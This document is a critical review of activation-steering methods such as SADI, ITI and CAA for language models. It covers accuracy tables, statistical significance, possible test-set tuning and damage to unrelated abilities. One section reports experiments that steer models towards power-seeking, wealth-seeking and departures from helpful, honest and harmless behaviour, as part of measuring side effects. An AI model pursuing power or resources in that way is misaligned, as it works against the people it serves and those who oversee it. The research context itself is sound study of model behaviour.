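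At moderate settings, steering slows the model only slightly. On Gemma-2-9B, Feng and colleagues measured 0.45 seconds per sample without steering, 0.46 with AUSteer, 0.47 with SADI and 0.50 with ITI. Memory use was 18 GB in all four cases. Over all seven tasks, SADI added just under two minutes to a 53-minute run. Writing the scaling into the weights would eliminate this extra time.

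## The gains over ITI and CAA, and how well they hold

Wang and colleagues report that SADI raises the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat by up to 14.69 points over the unsteered model, with the largest gain on StoryCloze. Its lead over other steering methods is smaller and varies a lot between tasks.

| Accuracy (%), Llama 2 7B Chat | Unsteered | ITI | CAA | SADI-HEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 65.06 | 68.50 | 74.65 | 79.75 |
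| COPA | 70.80 | 77.20 | 75.20 | 78.80 |
| BoolQ | 70.52 | 74.10 | 74.98 | 74.35 |
| Winogrande | 50.91 | 52.80 | 52.64 | 53.04 |
| Average of three other tasks | 65.55 | 67.15 | 67.16 | 68.21 |
| Average of all seven | 64.85 | 67.72 | 68.42 | 70.08 |

On average, SADI-HEAD is 2.36 points ahead of ITI and 1.66 ahead of CAA. Much of this lead comes from StoryCloze, where it beats ITI by 11.25 points and CAA by 5.10. StoryCloze and COPA together account for about three quarters of the total lead over CAA. On the other five tasks, SADI-HEAD leads CAA by only about 0.6 points on average, and CAA is ahead on BoolQ.

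ITI and CAA also have different strengths, so a user could run both and keep the better one for each task. SADI's lead on COPA shrinks to 1.6 points, or 8 of 500 questions, against the better of the two.

### Which leads are larger than chance

The SADI paper gives no error bars, but the sizes of the test sets allow an estimate. Suppose two methods answer shares p₁ and p₂ of n questions correctly. If their results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

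√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For SADI and CAA on COPA, this is

√( 0.788 × 0.212/500 + 0.752 × 0.248/500 ) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 points. SADI's lead of 3.6 points is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good methods would differ by at least that much in almost one comparison in five.

StoryCloze has about 1,500 test questions, which lowers the standard error to about 1.5 points. SADI leads CAA by more than three standard errors on this test and ITI by about seven. It also leads CAA by more than three on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. On Winogrande, SADI leads CAA by five questions out of 1,267, and on BoolQ, CAA leads SADI by about 0.6 standard errors. Both gaps are too small to favour either method.

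The independence assumption probably makes these estimates too cautious. All the methods answer the same questions, so they will tend to get the same easy ones right and the same hard ones wrong. Only the questions on which two methods disagree affect the difference between them. On COPA, SADI has 18 more right answers than CAA. If SADI alone was right on 30 questions and CAA alone on 12, the standard error would be about √42, or 6.5 questions, and the lead would be a convincing 2.8 standard errors. If the counts were 98 and 80, the lead would again be about 1.4 standard errors. One would need each method's answers to individual questions to know which case is closer to the truth.

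### Possible tuning on the test questions

A standard error accounts for chance in which questions were sampled, but not for the advantage a method gains if researchers choose its settings using the test questions. SADI needs a K and a δ for each task. Wang and colleagues list how many items they used for selecting elements and for testing, but no separate validation split for choosing K and δ.

Picking the best of several settings could bias the reported accuracy enough to matter. On COPA, an accuracy near 77% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If someone tried ten equally good settings and their errors were independent, the best would score about 1.5 standard errors above its true accuracy, or almost 3 points. The real bias would be smaller because the settings are all tested on the same questions, so their errors are correlated. It would also partly cancel out in a comparison with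 ITI and CAA if those methods had as many settings to choose from.

Wang and colleagues used the same 817 TruthfulQA questions to select the elements and to test SADI. The SADI paper also gives equal counts for selection and testing on MMLU, which suggests that they reused the questions there too but doesn't prove it. StoryCloze is therefore the only task where SADI's lead over CAA is clearly larger than chance and nothing suggests that the elements were selected on the test questions.

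Two tables also give different unsteered accuracies for BLOOMZ-7B on COPA, 76.40% and 70.8%. The second is the same as Llama 2 7B Chat's, so it may be a copying error. How much SADI helps BLOOMZ-7B depends on which baseline is correct, and the two differ by 28 questions, which is more than the gap between SADI and CAA on Llama 2.

### Choosing true answers and writing them

Wang and colleagues also tested SADI on three tasks in which the model writes its own answers: TriviaQA, ToxiGen and TruthfulQA. With SADI-HIDDEN, the variant that scales the hidden state, accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA doubled from 33.41% to 67.07%, or from 273 to 548 of the 817 questions. Oddly, the combined score for truth and informativeness on written answers fell from 66.50 to 25.38.

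Both results can be correct, because the multiple-choice score depends only on which of the supplied answers the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose steering lowers the probability of a true answer from 2% to 0.2% and the probability of a false one from 3% to 0.1%. The true answer is now the more probable of the two, so the model gets the question right, although it has become less likely to write either answer. Steering can therefore improve a multiple-choice score while making the model's writing worse, though Wang and colleagues do not establish that this is what happened. The multiple-choice figure is not a reliable guide for a user who wants a model that writes truthful answers.

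Luo and colleagues ran a cleaner multiple-choice test with SADI-HEAD, using a revised TruthfulQA in which each question has one true and one false answer. They averaged accuracy over three random assignments of the letters A and B to the answers, and chose each method's settings on a validation set. On Llama 3.1 8B, SADI raised accuracy from 72.0% to 81.0%, compared with 81.5% for CAA and 78.6% for ITI. On a 9B Gemma model, accuracy was already 83.5% without steering, and it reached 84.7% with SADI and 84.0% with either CAA or ITI. SADI seems to make Llama choose true answers more often, but no more often than a fixed vector does. The gap between SADI and CAA is well under one standard error on both models.

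### Prompting and fine-tuning

SADI's contrastive pairs come from labelled examples, so anyone who can use SADI could also put a few of those examples in the prompt. This works much better than SADI on SST5, where the model rates the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale. Five examples raise the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 28.24% to 53.21%, while SADI alone raises it to 35.43%. The examples make every prompt longer, whereas SADI adds almost nothing to the running time, but that is a small drawback compared with 18 more points of accuracy.

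Other steering methods have the same problem. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues note that plain prompting often beats steering on AxBench, a large benchmark for steering models towards given concepts. They present their method, FLAS, as the first learned method to beat prompting there consistently. FLAS learns to move activations in several steps along paths that differ between tokens. This is far more flexible than multiplying activations by a constant, but it requires training. They do not test SADI.

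Fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights on the task, also does much better than SADI in Wang and colleagues' experiments. It averages 90.59% on the six tasks they tested it on. SADI's scores on the seven multiple-choice tasks total about 490.6, so its average on any six of them is at most 81.8%. SADI is a poor substitute for fine-tuning on these tasks if someone has the labelled data and the resources to train and store a separate version of the model.

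SADI can instead outperform fine-tuning when the goal is a behaviour rather than a task with right answers. Luo and colleagues compared steering to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small matrices added to the model's weights. Llama 3.1 8B's written answers on TruthfulQA scored 75.9 with SADI and 55.4 with LoRA. The LoRA model was also much worse at arithmetic afterwards, scoring 29.0% on GSM8K, compared with 58.6% for SADI. They tested one standard LoRA configuration and say their comparison with fine-tuning is not exhaustive.

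### Results on newer models

Two 2026 papers, by Feng and colleagues in February and Luo and colleagues in May, test SADI alongside ITI and CAA on newer models. Both groups promote a rival method, so they may overstate how far SADI falls behind it. The comparison among SADI, ITI and CAA is less likely to be biased, since all three are baselines and neither group has an obvious interest in which does best.

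Feng and colleagues used the same contrastive pairs and prompts for every method and searched for the best settings for each. Their five tasks that have correct answers are BoolQ, COPA, Winogrande and two sets of arithmetic word problems, SVAMP and MAWPS.

| Average accuracy (%), five tasks | Unsteered | ITI | CAA | SADI-HEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.21 | 81.17 | 81.11 | 82.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.64 | 80.16 | 80.63 | 80.80 |

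SADI scores highest of the three methods on both models, but it leads CAA by only 0.94 points on Gemma and 0.17 on Qwen. The same formula as before gives a standard error of about one point for each lead. CAA, which uses a fixed vector, already provides most of the benefit. It gains 2.90 points over the unsteered model on Gemma, compared with 3.84 for SADI, and 1.99 on Qwen, compared with 2.16.

Feng and colleagues also give figures for Llama 2 7B Chat, but they copied those for BoolQ, COPA and Winogrande from earlier papers, so the agreement with Wang and colleagues' results is not a replication. They ran the arithmetic tasks themselves, and SADI had no clear advantage there. The model answered one more SVAMP question correctly with ITI than with SADI, and one more MAWPS question correctly with CAA than with SADI.

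SADI's most encouraging results are on COPA, where it beats CAA by 3.6 points on Llama 2, 3.0 on Gemma and 2.0 on Qwen, and also beats ITI on all three models. No single lead over CAA reaches two standard errors, but the combined lead is about 2.4 standard errors if we treat the three models as independent. That is fair evidence of a real advantage, though all three results rest on the same 500 questions. On BoolQ, CAA beats SADI on all three models, by at most 0.63 points.

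The COPA advantage would be hard to detect on a stronger model. When Feng and colleagues tested their own method on Llama 3.3 70B, the unsteered model answered 98.6% of COPA correctly, so steering could correct at most seven more answers. They did not run SADI on that model or any other above 9 billion parameters.

SADI's lead on toxicity is small but consistent. Feng and colleagues had the models continue prompts that often elicit toxic text and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. SADI beat ITI and CAA on all three models, leading CAA by 1.75 points on Llama 2, 0.33 on Gemma and 1.84 on Qwen. The researchers also steered the models towards responses that people prefer, and had GPT-5-mini compare the steered and original responses to 200 prompts. On this test, SADI beat both older methods on Llama 2 and Gemma but trailed both on Qwen, by no more than 2.5 points in any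 case.

### Damage to other abilities

SADI steers every input, including those unrelated to the steering goal. Luo and colleagues measured how this affects performance on unrelated tests. They steered models towards truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and a set of behaviours that depart from being helpful, honest and harmless. For each method and goal, they chose the strength that steered best. With the steering still on, they ran the models on tests including GSM8K and ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions), then averaged the results over the four goals.

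| Model and test | Unsteered | ITI | CAA | SADI-HEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA (written) | 46.1 | 66.8 | 76.8 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 75.2 | 20.6 | 14.0 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 66.3 | 29.1 | 25.0 | 48.8 |
| Gemma 9B, TruthfulQA (written) | 67.5 | 67.6 | 79.3 | 77.4 |
| Gemma 9B, GSM8K | 79.0 | 18.2 | 16.8 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 9B, ARC-Challenge | 59.0 | 27.4 | 22.2 | 45.6 |

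On Llama, SADI steers towards truthfulness about as well as CAA and preserves far more of the model's ability in arithmetic and science. Its side effects are still serious, though, as it lowers the GSM8K score by 16.6 points on Llama and 23.9 on Gemma. SADI has smaller side effects than CAA on Gemma, but it also steers the model less strongly towards all four goals.

The GSM8K figures come from a sample of 100 questions, so differences of a few points between methods mean little. SADI leads the older methods by at least 36.9 points on both models, which is far too much to be noise, and the methods rank the same on ARC-Challenge.

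A more serious problem is that Luo and colleagues added CAA's vectors at every layer and ITI's at every attention head, whereas Panickssery and colleagues had steered at a single layer and Li and colleagues at 48 heads. SADI changed only the K elements its mask selected. CAA scored 25.0% on ARC-Challenge, the score expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that this much steering had nearly disabled the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether SADI does less damage because it scales activations or simply because it changes fewer of them.

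Another of their experiments suggests that the number of places steered matters a great deal. It used a method that adds fixed vectors to the queries, the vectors an attention head uses to decide which tokens to read from. Steering every head of Llama 3.1 8B reduced its average on GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from 72.9% to 29.3%. When they left out the 20% of heads most likely to cause damage, the average was 56.6%. Leaving out those heads also lowered the TruthfulQA score from 65.6 to 58.2, still well above the unsteered 46.1. A version of CAA or ITI restricted to its usual layer or heads might therefore keep much more of the model's ability than the table shows.

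The loss also depends on the steering strength, which Luo and colleagues chose only for its effect on the target behaviour. A user who accepted a weaker effect could probably lose less than 16.6 points with SADI, and could probably reduce the losses with ITI and CAA too. A fair comparison would plot each method's loss on GSM8K against its steering effect over a range of strengths. Luo and colleagues did this for query steering and their own method, SKOP, but not for SADI.

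SKOP removes the parts of a query-steering vector that draw attention away from the tokens the model relies on. It kept 66.6% on GSM8K with Llama and 66.4% with Gemma, but its TruthfulQA scores, 65.9 and 74.8, were lower than SADI's. Of the eight steering methods, SKOP had the best average rank across all the steering and ability tests on both models, and SADI had the second best.
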